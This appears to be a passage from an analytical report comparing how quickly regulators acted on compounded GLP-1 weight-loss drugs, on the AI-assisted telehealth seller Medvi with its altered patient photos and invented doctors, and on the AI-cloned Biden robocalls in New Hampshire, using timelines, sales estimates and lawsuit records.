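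The letter does not ban compounded GLP-1 drugs, and no court has ruled on it. Empower had already received a warning letter about quality, FDA's *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharmacy* (2025), dated April 2, 2025, when the agency's investigators returned that November. The earlier letter followed an inspection in September and October 2024, and Fierce Pharma's *Texas outsourcer in Lilly's compounded tirzepatide lawsuit hit with FDA warning letter* described it as a long list of production problems.

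If the FDA first took formal action against copying on September 18, 2026, the enforcement lag is 512 days for semaglutide pharmacies, instead of 138, and 562 days for tirzepatide pharmacies. Both figures are upper limits, because an earlier letter may have made the same charge. They are still better measures of how quickly the FDA acted against the conduct it set out to stop.

*A “New Era” of Consumer Medicine?*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, doubts that guidance and warning letters will be enough. Makary had told CNBC that he expected to see the end of unlawful mass compounding in 2026, and the article says the agency may find its usual approach "too cumbersome" for that. It also considers Congress unlikely to take up compounding soon.

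### The proposal on bulk ingredients

The FDA is also trying to close the other route open to outsourcing facilities. On April 30, 2026, it proposed keeping semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, off the 503B bulks list. It has to consider public comments, which were due by the end of June, before making a final decision, and it had not made one as of July.

The immediate effect would be smaller than some coverage suggests. Neither semaglutide nor tirzepatide is now on the 503B bulks list or in shortage, so outsourcing facilities already cannot lawfully make them from bulk ingredients. A final decision would mainly stop them from regaining that right on grounds of clinical need. It would not apply to pharmacies operating under section 503A, such as Empower's. Liraglutide was still on the shortage list in May, and Health Law Advisor's *FDA Proposal Would Leave Semaglutide,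 Tirzepatide, and Liraglutide Off 503B Bulks List* points out that outsourcing facilities could continue making it for that reason.

According to the proposal, the Outsourcing Facilities Association and a company called BPI Labs had nominated semaglutide for the list, arguing that some patients need doses that Novo doesn't sell. They said that between 5% and 15% of people are "hyper-responders" who need less of the drug, and that injector pens deliver only fixed doses. They also said that some older patients have trouble swallowing tablets and would do better with a version that dissolves in the mouth.

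FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026) rejects these points. The nominators gave no source for the 5% to 15% figure, and the trial they cited does not mention hyper-responders. Novo already sells low-dose pens, and the label recommends that doctors consider delaying a dose increase if a patient tolerates the drug badly. Patients who can't swallow a tablet can take the injection. As for higher doses, a trial that compared 8 mg and 16 mg with 2 mg found no significant improvement in blood sugar control. Patients on 16 mg lost significantly more weight, but side effects were more common at both higher doses.

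On this evidence, the FDA has the stronger medical argument. The nominators mostly described patients who might exist and did not show that the approved products do not meet their needs. But the agency had also ruled out in advance the arguments that matter most to customers, because it does not consider price, convenience or supply problems when it decides whether there is a clinical need.

### Patients, safety and price

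As the wind-down periods ended, news outlets assumed the trade would shrink quickly. ClearHealthCosts' *Patients cut off from cheaper obesity drugs as the FDA halts sales* (2025) quotes a New York Times report that hundreds of thousands of Americans would soon lose access to the cheaper drugs. In MPR News' *Minnesota doctor says FDA weight-loss drug cutoff is ‘devastating’ for patients* (2025), a doctor called the cutoff "devastating" for patients.

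A year later, many people were still using compounded GLP-1 drugs. Novo estimates that 1.5 million people in the United States use them, according to EMARKETER's *Compounded GLP-1s face renewed FDA scrutiny*. Novo wants the FDA to act against compounders, so it has a reason to prefer a high estimate. In a Gallup survey that PharmaVoice reported in July 2026, about 20% of people taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss were not on an FDA-approved product, and another 12% weren't sure.

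Compounders had an estimated 30% of the market at their peak in 2024, so their share seems to have fallen, but this does not show that fewer people are buying their products. Gallup also found that nearly four times as many Americans were taking weight-loss drugs as two years earlier. If the two shares were comparable, the number of people on unapproved versions would have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level (4 × 20 ÷ 30). They are only roughly comparable, since one describes the market and the other is self-reported.

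The FDA's case against the drugs is mainly about safety. Nobody reviews a compounded drug for safety, effectiveness or quality before it goes on sale. The agency has received reports of dosing errors that led to hospital treatment, and of people taking more than the approved dose. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Moves to Restrict Mass-Marketed Compounded GLP-1 Products* (2026) also describes complaints about injections that arrived warm, and fraudulent labels that listed pharmacies that did not exist or had no connection to the product. Injuries are probably underreported, because most state-licensed pharmacies don't have to tell the FDA about them.

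*Are off-brand versions of popular weight loss drugs safe?* (Hille, 2026) reports that calls to the Maryland Poison Center about compounded GLP-1 drugs rose by 1500% between 2020 and 2025. The number of calls in 2020 was probably tiny, though, because the shortages had not yet begun. A research letter in *JAMA* found that online sellers often filled orders without checking for risk factors such as a history of eating disorders. *GLP-1 compounder issues recall for copycat Zepbound* (Gardner, 2026) reports that a compounder recalled its copy of Zepbound in October 2026.

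These reports establish that the drugs have harmed people, but not how often, or whether the rate is higher than for Wegovy and Zepbound, which also cause nausea and vomiting. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many people take each product and record injuries the same way for each. Quality also varies between pharmacies. Janice Jin Hwang, an endocrinologist at the University of North Carolina, told Scientific American that some have very good controls and others may not.

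Compounders and their supporters defend compounded drugs on price and access. Many patients turned to these drugs because their insurers wouldn't cover the branded ones and they couldn't afford them on their own. *'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that proponents also point to patients who need an individualized version. Novo and Lilly respond that compounded drugs raise safety concerns. They have sued telehealth companies and compounders, and have asked the FDA to bar compounders from using their active ingredients. Both companies earn more when a patient switches to the branded drug, though that doesn't make their safety claims wrong.

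Congress wrote the exemption for shortages, not for drugs that people can't afford, so the argument about price, though serious, does not refute the FDA's legal point. Cheaper branded drugs or wider insurance coverage would address the price problem directly, but the FDA controls neither. If the agency stops the copies before either happens, some patients will probably stop treatment or look for riskier sources. The FDA has already warned telehealth companies for selling retatrutide, which it has not approved for any use and which compounders may not lawfully make.

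Meanwhile, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), has been more lenient with other drugs. Its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), a notice due for publication on October 30, says that HHS does not intend to act against pharmacies that compound certain other peptides, which are small protein-like molecules. HHS cited patient access, since approved products are lacking. The policy applies while the FDA writes the rules on which ingredients pharmacies may use, and the notice gives no end date.

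## Medvi: a two-person company that sold compounded drugs with AI

Medvi opened in September 2024, while pharmacies could still lawfully copy both weight-loss drugs, but it made most of its money after that permission ended. It is unusually well documented because New York Times reporters saw its accounts and a former marketing partner sued it.

### How Gallagher built the company

Before Medvi, Matthew Gallagher ran Watch Gang, which sold wristwatches by subscription, hired 60 people and never made a profit. In 2024 he met a co-founder of CareValidate, an Atlanta company whose software connects telehealth customers with doctors who can prescribe and pharmacies that ship. OpenLoop Health, in Des Moines, Iowa, sells a similar service. With these suppliers, Gallagher did not need to employ a doctor or own a pharmacy. He used AI for the website, advertisements, checkout and customer service.

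According to the profile that The Star reprinted, he built the site with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and made pictures and videos with Midjourney and Runway. He also wrote AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to pass information between his software systems. The $20,000 covered the software and the first month of marketing. Medvi LLC was registered on April 4, 2024, according to *Class Action Complaint* (2025), which a customer's lawyers filed against OpenLoop, so the two months of building fell within the five months between registration and opening.

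The AI customer service was unreliable at first. The chatbot made up prices, which Gallagher honored, and told people Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it didn't. It transferred anyone who wanted a human to Gallagher's own phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before CareValidate and OpenLoop began to handle them. He also replaced his AI accounting tools with an accounting firm and hired a law firm, media agencies and two contract engineers. His only employee was his brother Elliot, who joined in April 2025.

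Medvi had two people on its payroll, but other firms employed most of the people who did the work, including its prescribers and pharmacists. Hims & Hers had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025, but comparing the two headcounts makes Medvi look leaner than it was. Medvi kept 16.2% of its sales as profit, about $65 million, compared with 5.5% at Hims & Hers.

Many other sellers bought the same package of services from OpenLoop. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* reports that OpenLoop's clients include more than 170 organizations. Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, describes a guide in which OpenLoop offered prospective partners page layouts and marketing strategies as well as prescribing, pharmacy services and payment handling. By buying these services, a newcomer could have achieved much of Medvi's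 speed without using AI.

### How late Medvi entered and how long it ran

Medvi gained 300 customers in its first month, 1,000 more in its second, and had 250,000 by the end of 2025. Going from 1,300 to 250,000 in 14 months means doubling about every eight weeks on average. The company's dates give these lags:

| Lag | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry lag | Shortages begin, some time in 2022 | Medvi opens, September 2024 | 20 to 32 months |
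| Notice lag | Medvi opens, September 2024 | First lawsuit and first press report, May 2025 | about 8 months |
| Response lag | First lawsuit and first press report, May 2025 | FDA warning letter, February 20, 2026 | about 9 months |
| Enforcement lag | Medvi opens, September 2024 | FDA warning letter, February 20, 2026 | about 17 months |

The entry lag is long because Medvi followed other companies into the market. Hims & Hers and Ro, another large telehealth company, were already selling GLP-1 drugs when Gallagher decided that he could do the same thing more efficiently. Medvi did build and grow its business quickly.

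The enforcement lag starts on the day Medvi opened because misleading advertising was already unlawful. The notice lag could be shorter than eight months. On May 13, 2025, Jona Siuksta sued Medvi over unwanted text messages, and the online magazine Futurism published the first press report the same month. Its writer found that Reddit users were already warning one another about Medvi's billing and damaged vials.

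In September 2025 the National Consumers League, a US advocacy group, joined other organizations in asking the FTC to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* reports that the league objected to phrases such as "doctor-approved" because it thought they would confuse people about whether anyone had tested the drugs for safety. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against Medvi since then.

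The FDA sent Medvi a warning letter five months after that request, in its batch of 30. BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* described the recipients as "smaller telehealth companies", although Medvi had just finished a year with $401 million in sales. The FDA's objections were typical of the batch. It cited pictures of vials and bottles with Medvi's name on them, and text claiming the "same active ingredient" as Wegovy and the other branded products. The agency threatened seizure or an injunction if Medvi did not fix the violations.

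### Sales before each warning

Medvi has not published monthly sales, but four figures allow a rough estimate of them. In May 2025 the company claimed on its website to have "50,000+" patients. It had sales of $401 million in 2025 and ended the year with 250,000 customers. In the spring of 2026 Gallagher said it was taking in more than $3 million a day.

One method assumes that sales rose by the same amount every month in 2025. If January's sales are one unit, February's are two and December's are twelve, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 units. One unit is then $401 million ÷ 78, or $5.14 million. January to May account for 15 units, June to September for 30 and October to December for 33. Continuing the same monthly increase to February 20, 2026 adds 13 units for January and 10 for the first 20 days of February (20/28 of 14).

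The other method assumes that sales were proportional to the number of customers, and that this number rose in a straight line from zero in January to 50,000 at the end of May, and then to 250,000 at the end of December. The average was therefore 25,000 customers for the first five months and 150,000 for the next seven, or 1,175,000 customer-months in all. Dividing $401 million by that total gives $341 per customer per month. The same line extends into 2026.

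| Period | Equal monthly increases | Sales follow customers |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025, up to the first press report | $77 million | $43 million |
| June to September 2025, up to the request to the FTC | $154 million | $146 million |
| October 2025 to February 20, 2026, up to the FDA's letter | $288 million | $373 million |
| Total | $519 million | $562 million |

Both columns exclude 2024 sales, which were probably a few million dollars. They date the press report to the end of May and the request to the FTC to the end of September, because only the months are certain.

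The second method depends on a customer count that Medvi advertised on a page with fake patients. Its $341 a month also looks high, since Medvi charged as little as $179 for the first month and one customer paid $279.99 for a month of pills. But the first method reaches only $2.5 million a day by March 2026, less than Gallagher reported. New products may explain that difference, because Medvi started selling erectile dysfunction drugs in February and signed up 50,000 customers for them in a month. The true figures probably lie between the two columns.

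By either method, Medvi sold far more during the response lag than during the notice lag, although the response lag was only about a month longer. Between 85% and 92% of the sales in the table came after the first press report. The end of the shortage exemption also made little visible difference. The FDA stopped tolerating pharmacies' copies of semaglutide on April 24, 2025, and by the end of that month Medvi had made only $27 million to $51 million of its $401 million in sales for the year.

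A faster FDA would not necessarily have kept all of this money from Medvi, since Gallagher gave his figure of more than $3 million a day several weeks after the warning letter.

### Altered patients and invented doctors

*This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked “Before-and-After” Photos*, a Futurism report by Harrison Dupré, began with an advertisement for Medvi that showed a box of Ozempic with garbled lettering. The advertisement led to the company's site, and Dupré then searched for the origin of the patient photographs. "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds on Medvi's drugs, was a Reddit user who lost weight in 2016 and 2017 after he gave up drinking. His pictures had appeared in the Daily Mail in 2018, and someone had changed the face, apparently with AI. The photographs of "Sandra K" came from a 2021 Newsweek article.

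The doctors on the site were real people, but Tzvi Doron, the only one who answered Harrison Dupré, said he had nothing to do with Medvi and wanted his name removed.

Within days of the report, the photographs disappeared from the home page of medvi.org, the company's main site. But Harrison Dupré, in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy*, found an archived copy of the site from March 2026 that again showed before-and-after pictures of Melissa, Sandra and Michael, now with completely different bodies and faces. The new Sandra's fingers melted into her phone. The Times had reported that Gallagher replaced the early pictures with photographs of real customers.

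By then the fake doctors were in Medvi's ads on Facebook and Instagram. Buntz, who had found more than 5,000 active ads, looked up some of the doctors in them. The page of "Dr. Robert Whitworth", who promoted an erectile dysfunction drug, gave a Montana address that does not seem to exist, and Facebook listed the page as an "Entertainment website". Business Insider found a "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" with an Angolan phone number, on a page that had once belonged to a gospel musician. This suggests that someone bought or took over old accounts, perhaps because Meta scrutinizes new ones more. Moneywise repeats a social media allegation, which nobody seems to have verified, that more than 800 Facebook accounts posed as doctors for Medvi.

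After Business Insider put its findings to Gallagher, the number of active advertisements that mentioned Medvi fell from over 5,000 to roughly 2,800. This drop of more than 40% came faster than anything a regulator had achieved. However, the count is a poor measure of exposure, because a few advertisements may draw most of the views. It also does not show how many of the remaining advertisements still used invented doctors.

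Buntz judged that the fake doctors went beyond the problems regulators had so far identified at Medvi. The closest official action was probably a letter about AI-generated weight-loss pictures that 35 attorneys general sent to Meta in December 2025, about seven months after the first press report. If only actions aimed at Medvi count, regulators had still not responded to its altered patient pictures by December 2026, a lag of at least 18 months.

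### The affiliates

Gallagher blamed many of the fake doctors on affiliates, outside marketers who earn a fee for each customer they bring in. He told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through them.

Court filings suggest that affiliates were important to Medvi from its first month. Keeler describes a September 2024 contract between Medvi and The Offer, a Canadian firm that used online personalities and paid advertisements to send people to its clients' websites. Medvi agreed to pay for each visitor who became a customer and to put tracking code on its pages so The Offer could count these customers.

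The Offer later said in court that it had brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue a month. Both methods above give Medvi sales of about $41 million in August 2025, so even $20 million from The Offer would have been about half. The Offer was suing for unpaid fees, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but its claim is hard to reconcile with affiliates being a marginal part of the business. Gallagher gave his 30% figure after Medvi had dropped The Offer, so the two may not conflict.

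The relationship ended in August 2025, when Remedy Meds, a rival telehealth seller that also used OpenLoop, bought The Offer's business and with it a year of data about Medvi's customers. Medvi removed the tracking code and left two invoices totaling $1,061,535 unpaid. In a sworn statement, Gallagher said that Medvi had the money "but chooses not to" pay. In early March 2026, a Los Angeles judge issued attachment orders, which let The Offer secure a claim on assets of Medvi and of Gallagher, who had personally guaranteed the payments. The orders protect The Offer while the case continues and are not a final judgment.

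The Offer, a private company with a contract, sued in December and obtained a binding order against Medvi about three months later. No regulator is known to have obtained one.

### Medvi's replies

Gallagher responded to the criticism on social media and in a statement on April 8, 2026. He denied that the FDA had written to his company. He said the site in the letter, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate and contained outdated text, and that his company's real address was medvi.org. He also said that Medvi had made the affiliate remove the material and that the affiliate had replied to the FDA.

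Several details cast doubt on this account. The letter named Medvi LLC and, according to Buntz, used one of Medvi's own email addresses. The letter's street address and suite number match those that the *Class Action Complaint* gives for the registered agent of the Medvi company behind medvi.org. When Harrison Dupré first looked at medvi.io in May 2025, it had no affiliate disclaimer and directed questions to an address at medvi.org. She asked Medvi who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site, but got no answer.

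Even if an affiliate did run medvi.io, the FDA's objection would also have applied to medvi.org. During the FDA's review in December 2025, the medvi.org home page showed the same AI-generated images of bottles with Medvi's name on them. The images disappeared after the letter, but in April 2026 another page on medvi.org still showed a "Medvi Pharmacy" label with instructions to take "one table" by mouth twice a day.

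Medvi said that it had only "recently become aware" of advertisements that might show AI-generated practitioners, and that it now prohibited them. Gallagher had told Business Insider that the company's policy was either to disclose when an actor or AI portrayed a doctor or not to use such portrayals. The small print on Medvi's website also warned that people in its advertisements might be actors or AI playing doctors. The company had therefore already considered the possibility, so its claim of recent discovery is not very convincing. On April 3 Gallagher also compared the invented doctors to stock photographs.

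He also defended the business model more broadly, arguing that selling other firms' medical services under one's own brand makes health care more accessible and has pushed drug companies to lower their prices. That is an argument for cheap telehealth, which a seller could offer without fake patients.

### The lawsuits

Keeler counted five cases that involve Medvi as of April 2026:

| Case | Filed | Complaint | Last reported state |
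|---|---|---|---|
| Siuksta v. MEDVi, federal court in Florida | May 2025 | Unwanted text messages | Medvi did not respond, and Siuksta withdrew the case |
| Starling v. MEDVi, federal court in California | About November 2025 | Unwanted text messages | Medvi denied sending unlawful texts |
| Day v. OpenLoop, federal court in Delaware | November 2025 | Tirzepatide pills that could not work | OpenLoop asked the court to dismiss the case |
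| The Offer v. MEDVi, state court in Los Angeles | December 2025 | Unpaid affiliate fees | Judge allowed attachment of assets |
| James v. Medvi, federal court in California | March 2026 | Spam email sent by affiliates | Newly filed |

Siuksta could have asked for a default judgment but withdrew instead, so Keeler suspects a settlement. A sixth plaintiff appears to have sued the wrong company, an unrelated telehealth firm called Medvidi, over text messages that linked to medvi.org.

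The spam case could cost Medvi the most. Dallas James's lawyers say an affiliate sent him an email from a nonsense address, with "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA" as the sender's location. They are asking for $1,000 per email on behalf of what they say are at least 100,000 people. At one email each, that would be at least $100 million, more than Medvi's 2025 profit. To win that much, they would have to persuade the court to let the case proceed as a class action and to hold Medvi responsible for its affiliates' emails.

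Darby Day's case concerns the drug itself, and Medvi is not a defendant. Day, who lives in North Carolina, paid Medvi $279.99 for a month of tablets containing tirzepatide, L-carnitine and vitamin B12. He says he never consulted a licensed clinician and only gave his medical history, height and weight. He took the tablets for a little over a week, noticed no effect and stopped. His lawyers argue that the tablets could not have worked, because digestive enzymes destroy tirzepatide before it reaches the blood. They also allege that OpenLoop controls Triad Rx, the pharmacy that supplied the tablets, and that Medvi was one of about a dozen nearly identical storefronts selling the same pills.

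OpenLoop says that compounding is legal and that no law requires FDA approval for a compounded tirzepatide tablet. That may be correct, but it does not show that the tablets work. The label told Day to dissolve them under his tongue, which would avoid some of the digestion that his lawyers describe. But Eli Lilly told Fierce Healthcare that nobody has studied any oral tirzepatide product in humans, so there is no evidence that enough of the drug reaches the blood that way either. OpenLoop also points out that Day's lawyers do not claim that OpenLoop owns Medvi.

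### Since May 2026

Very little about Medvi seems to have become public since May 2026. No agency appears to have announced a penalty, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these cases. Bloomberg Government did not name Medvi among the recipients of the FDA's June letters. Hughes reported that the FTC sued Hims & Hers, another telehealth company, in July, ten months after the consumer groups' request.

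No published figure shows whether Medvi is meeting the projection of $1.8 billion in sales for 2026, either. Reaching it would take an average of $4.9 million a day, so sales would have had to keep growing well past that spring's level. Gallagher expected much of the growth to come from products other than weight-loss drugs. He thought the men's health business would overtake GLP-1 drugs within about four months. Medvi had also added meal deliveries in March and planned to sell hormone therapy for women. If he was right, Medvi now depends much less on compounded weight-loss drugs than it did when the FDA wrote to it.

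## AI-generated voices in robocalls

The FDA took about 17 months to write to Medvi, while the FCC took 18 days to respond to robocalls that imitated President Biden. Thousands of New Hampshire voters received the calls, in a cloned version of his voice, on January 21, 2024. On February 8, the commission published a ruling that a 1991 law already covered cloned voices. However, newspapers had been reporting phone scams with cloned voices for 11 months by then, and the commission relied on other rules when it fined the people behind the Biden calls.

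### The 1991 law and the doubt about cloned voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) makes it illegal to call a home, cell phone or emergency line using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person has agreed in advance, with some exceptions, such as emergencies. Congress treated these calls more strictly than calls from live people because it thought they were a greater nuisance. Under the FCC's rules, callers must also identify themselves, and those selling something need written consent and must offer a way to opt out of further calls.

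Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded". The obvious case in 1991 was a machine playing a tape. A modern voice-cloning program can use a recording of a person, often a short one, to speak any text in that person's voice. Connected to a chatbot, it can also hold a conversation, so a company could present its automated sales calls as equivalent to calls from a live agent.

The FCC had already rejected a similar argument. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), the notice that opened the FCC's inquiry into AI calls, describes a 2020 dispute over "soundboard" systems, in which a live agent listens to the customer and chooses which recorded clips to play. Companies that wanted an exemption said this was as good as talking to a person, but the commission replied that the TCPA makes no exception for "functional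 equivalents" of a live caller. In 2023 a federal appeals court also described artificial voices as including those generated by AI. So by the time cloned voices became common, callers could still dispute the law's meaning but were unlikely to win.

A harder case is a live person who speaks through software that makes them sound like somebody else. The commission asked about this in 2023 but did not directly address it in the ruling. It reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", so it is arguable whether the ruling covers a live speaker. A scammer who uses such software is committing fraud either way.

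### When cheap voice cloning arrived

This gap can reasonably be dated from January 23, 2023, when the startup ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice generator to the public. Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events* reported that a little over a week later the company was already dealing with "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". Vice found that members of the forum 4chan appeared to have used the product to make celebrities' voices say racist things, in clips posted online rather than in phone calls. By May, according to the security company Recorded Future (2023), many cloning services were free and the others rarely cost more than $5 a month.

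Reports of phone scams followed quickly. On March 5, 2023, the Washington Post described people who thought relatives were calling them for help. On March 20, the FTC warned consumers that a caller who claims to be a family member in trouble may be using a cloned voice, and advised them to call the relative on a number they know.

When the FTC announced a workshop on voice cloning for January 28, 2020, it described the family emergency scam and a version in which a crook poses as a company executive and asks an employee for a payment. Officials therefore foresaw two of the main abuses three years before the tools were cheap, though they had little to act against yet. The Collingridge dilemma thus fits voice cloning less neatly than it first appears.

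The FCC opened its inquiry on November 16, 2023. It asked how to define AI, whether callers should have to disclose its use, and whether generated voices should carry a digital watermark. It also said that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing ban. On January 16, 2024, the deadline for replies to other people's comments, 26 state attorneys general urged the commission to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The New Hampshire calls went out five days later.

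### The New Hampshire calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states, organized the calls in three days. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), the order that confirmed his fine, reconstructs the events from emails and interviews. On Friday, January 19, he asked a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, for a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made two versions with ElevenLabs' software and sent them back 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

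The fake Biden told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and skip Tuesday's primary. Kramer had the calls show the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, ending at 7:12 p.m. on Sunday.

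The notice lag was less than a day. The former chair received a puzzled call from a voter at about 6:17 that evening and complained to the state attorney general's office the next morning. All 9,581 calls had gone out by then, so the agencies' response could only affect later callers.

Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had falsified the number. By January 31, the phone industry's tracing group had identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that first put some of them on the network. On February 6 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying unlawful robocalls and told all other US carriers that they could block its traffic if it did not act within 48 hours. On February 7 Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting had used, answered the FCC's subpoena and identified Kramer as the client. The magician publicly named Kramer on February 23, and Kramer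 admitted his role three days later.

| Date | Event | Time since the calls |
|---|---|---|
| January 22, 2024 | Former party chair complains to the state | 1 day |
| February 6, 2024 | FCC and state officials order phone companies to stop | 16 days |
| February 8, 2024 | FCC publishes its ruling on AI voices | 18 days |
| May 23, 2024 | FCC proposes fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo; New Hampshire announces criminal charges | 123 days |
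| August 21, 2024 | Lingo settles for $1 million | 213 days |
| September 26, 2024 | FCC confirms Kramer's fine | 249 days |
| June 2025 | Jury acquits Kramer | about 17 months |
| November 2025 | Federal court orders Kramer to pay three voters | about 22 months |

### The penalties and who paid them

The FCC imposed the $6 million fine under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans falsifying a caller's number in order to defraud or cause harm. Its staff verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer would have broken the same law if he had hired a human impressionist. The commission treated the cloned voice mainly as evidence that he meant to deceive people.

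The case against Lingo was also about caller ID. Carriers must attach a digital label to a call that tells other carriers how confident they are that the caller may use the number. According to the FCC's (2024) announcement of the proposed fines, Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, which made them harder for other carriers to spot. Lingo settled in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), agreeing to pay $1 million, half the proposed fine, and to check its customers more carefully, as the law firm Mintz (2024) reported.

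New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). The jury considered 11 of each and acquitted him on all of them. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not approved it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because Biden was not on the ballot and the message never named him. These arguments depend on unusual features of that primary, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election.

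Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. This is hard to reconcile with the message he sent the magician the morning after the calls, a link to the news coverage with the word "shhhhhhh", and with his silence for another five weeks. He has said that regulations would never have changed without him, but when the calls went out the inquiry was two months old and the attorneys general had already asked for the ruling, so at most he probably brought the ruling forward.

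The League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer and the phone companies in March 2024, partly under the TCPA. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled by agreeing to take steps against similar calls. Kramer never appeared in court, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reported that he refused to pay the voters or the $6 million fine. Lingo's $1 million is the only payment that anyone involved is known to have agreed to make.

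The government may never collect the fine. The Supreme Court ruled on June 4, 2026 that the FCC's fines are constitutional, but only because nobody has to pay one until the Justice Department sues and wins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the trial would start from scratch and the commission's findings would carry no special weight. Interest does not build up in the meantime, so Kramer loses little by waiting. The government would have strong evidence, since he told investigators that he chose the number deliberately, but it would have to convince a jury that he intended to defraud people or cause harm. He has already told one jury that he meant the calls as a warning.

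### How the starting date changes the answer

| Starting event | Date | Days until the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| FTC workshop on voice cloning | January 28, 2020 | 1,472 |
| ElevenLabs releases its voice generator | January 23, 2023 | 381 |
| Washington Post reports on family scams | March 5, 2023 | 340 |
| FTC warns consumers | March 20, 2023 | 325 |
| FCC opens its inquiry | November 16, 2023 | 84 |
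| New Hampshire calls | January 21, 2024 | 18 |

The 18-day figure is accurate for the Biden calls, but the ruling covers every call that uses an AI-generated voice, so the response lag is better measured from the first public report of cloned voices in phone scams. If that was the Post's article, the FTC's warning came 15 days later and the first act with legal force came 340 days later. The 340-day figure may be too low, since the FTC was already discussing such scams in 2020.

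The entry lags differ just as much. Kramer made his calls 363 days after ElevenLabs released its tool, while the scammers in the Post's article were active within 41 days, if they used the new generation of tools at all.

The FCC also acted against Lingo two days before it published the ruling, so the enforcement lag measured from the ruling is minus two days. The FCC already had rules that it could use against the carrier.

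### Why the FCC could move quickly

The commission acted through a declaratory ruling, which required no new law or rule and took effect on the day of its release, although how far courts must follow one is a separate question. The inquiry had also completed much of the preparatory work. In the ruling, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the commission confirmed the view it had stated in November and noted that no commenter opposed it. USTelecom, the phone carriers' trade association, had asked for the same clarification. By contrast, a trade group sued the FDA twice when it closed the exemption for compounded drugs.

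The victim's identity probably determined the timing. The White House confirmed within a day that the call was fake, and by January 31 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had proposed the ruling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* describes the proposal as an apparent reaction to the calls and to the attorneys general. The commissioners voted on February 2, according to Akin's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the FCC announced that the vote was unanimous. But one commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissented from Kramer's final fine in September.

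The FCC also acted faster against Kramer than it had in an earlier political robocall case. It fined him in just over eight months, but it did not fine John Burkman and Jacob Wohl until 2023 for calls they organized in 2020 to discourage voting.

The FCC's next step suggests that the old statute did more than the publicity to speed up the ruling. In August 2024 the agency proposed rules that would define AI-generated calls, require callers to disclose them, and protect beneficial uses of the technology. Because these rules would create new duties, the FCC had to publish a proposal and collect comments first. Consumer groups were still filing theirs on November 15 (Saunders and Carter, 2024, *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*). The FCC had gone from its inquiry to the ruling in 84 days, but the disclosure rule was still a proposal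 about three months after the agency introduced it. Donald Trump had won the presidential election ten days before the November 15 filing, and the FCC's leadership then changed. Ramer reported in June 2025 that the agency had since shown signs of loosening regulation, and the Associated Press reported the same that November.

### Did the ruling reduce AI calls?

The FCC's complaint figures cannot show whether the ruling reduced AI-voice robocalls, because they cover unwanted calls and texts of all kinds. The FCC received about 164,000 complaints in 2021, 119,000 in 2022 and 77,420 in 2023 up to October 23, a rate of about 95,000 a year. Complaints were already falling well before the ruling, while voice cloning was becoming cheap, so a further fall after 2024 would not show that the ruling worked.

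It would be difficult to use complaints to count AI calls separately, because people fail to recognize the most convincing voice clones. In its inquiry, the FCC asked how consumers would realize that they were talking to an AI-generated voice. The disclosure rule would have helped a little, but only with callers who obeyed it. Estimates of the money lost are also poor. The FCC cited a range of $3.5 billion to $20 billion a year for all phone scams, from an article published two years before ElevenLabs released its tool.

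The FCC claims that its actions against particular robocall campaigns cut scam calls about car warranties by 99% and calls about student loans by 88% within a month. These actions came before the ruling and were not about AI. The drops are encouraging evidence for acting through carriers, but they do not show what the callers did next, and some may have switched to a different story.

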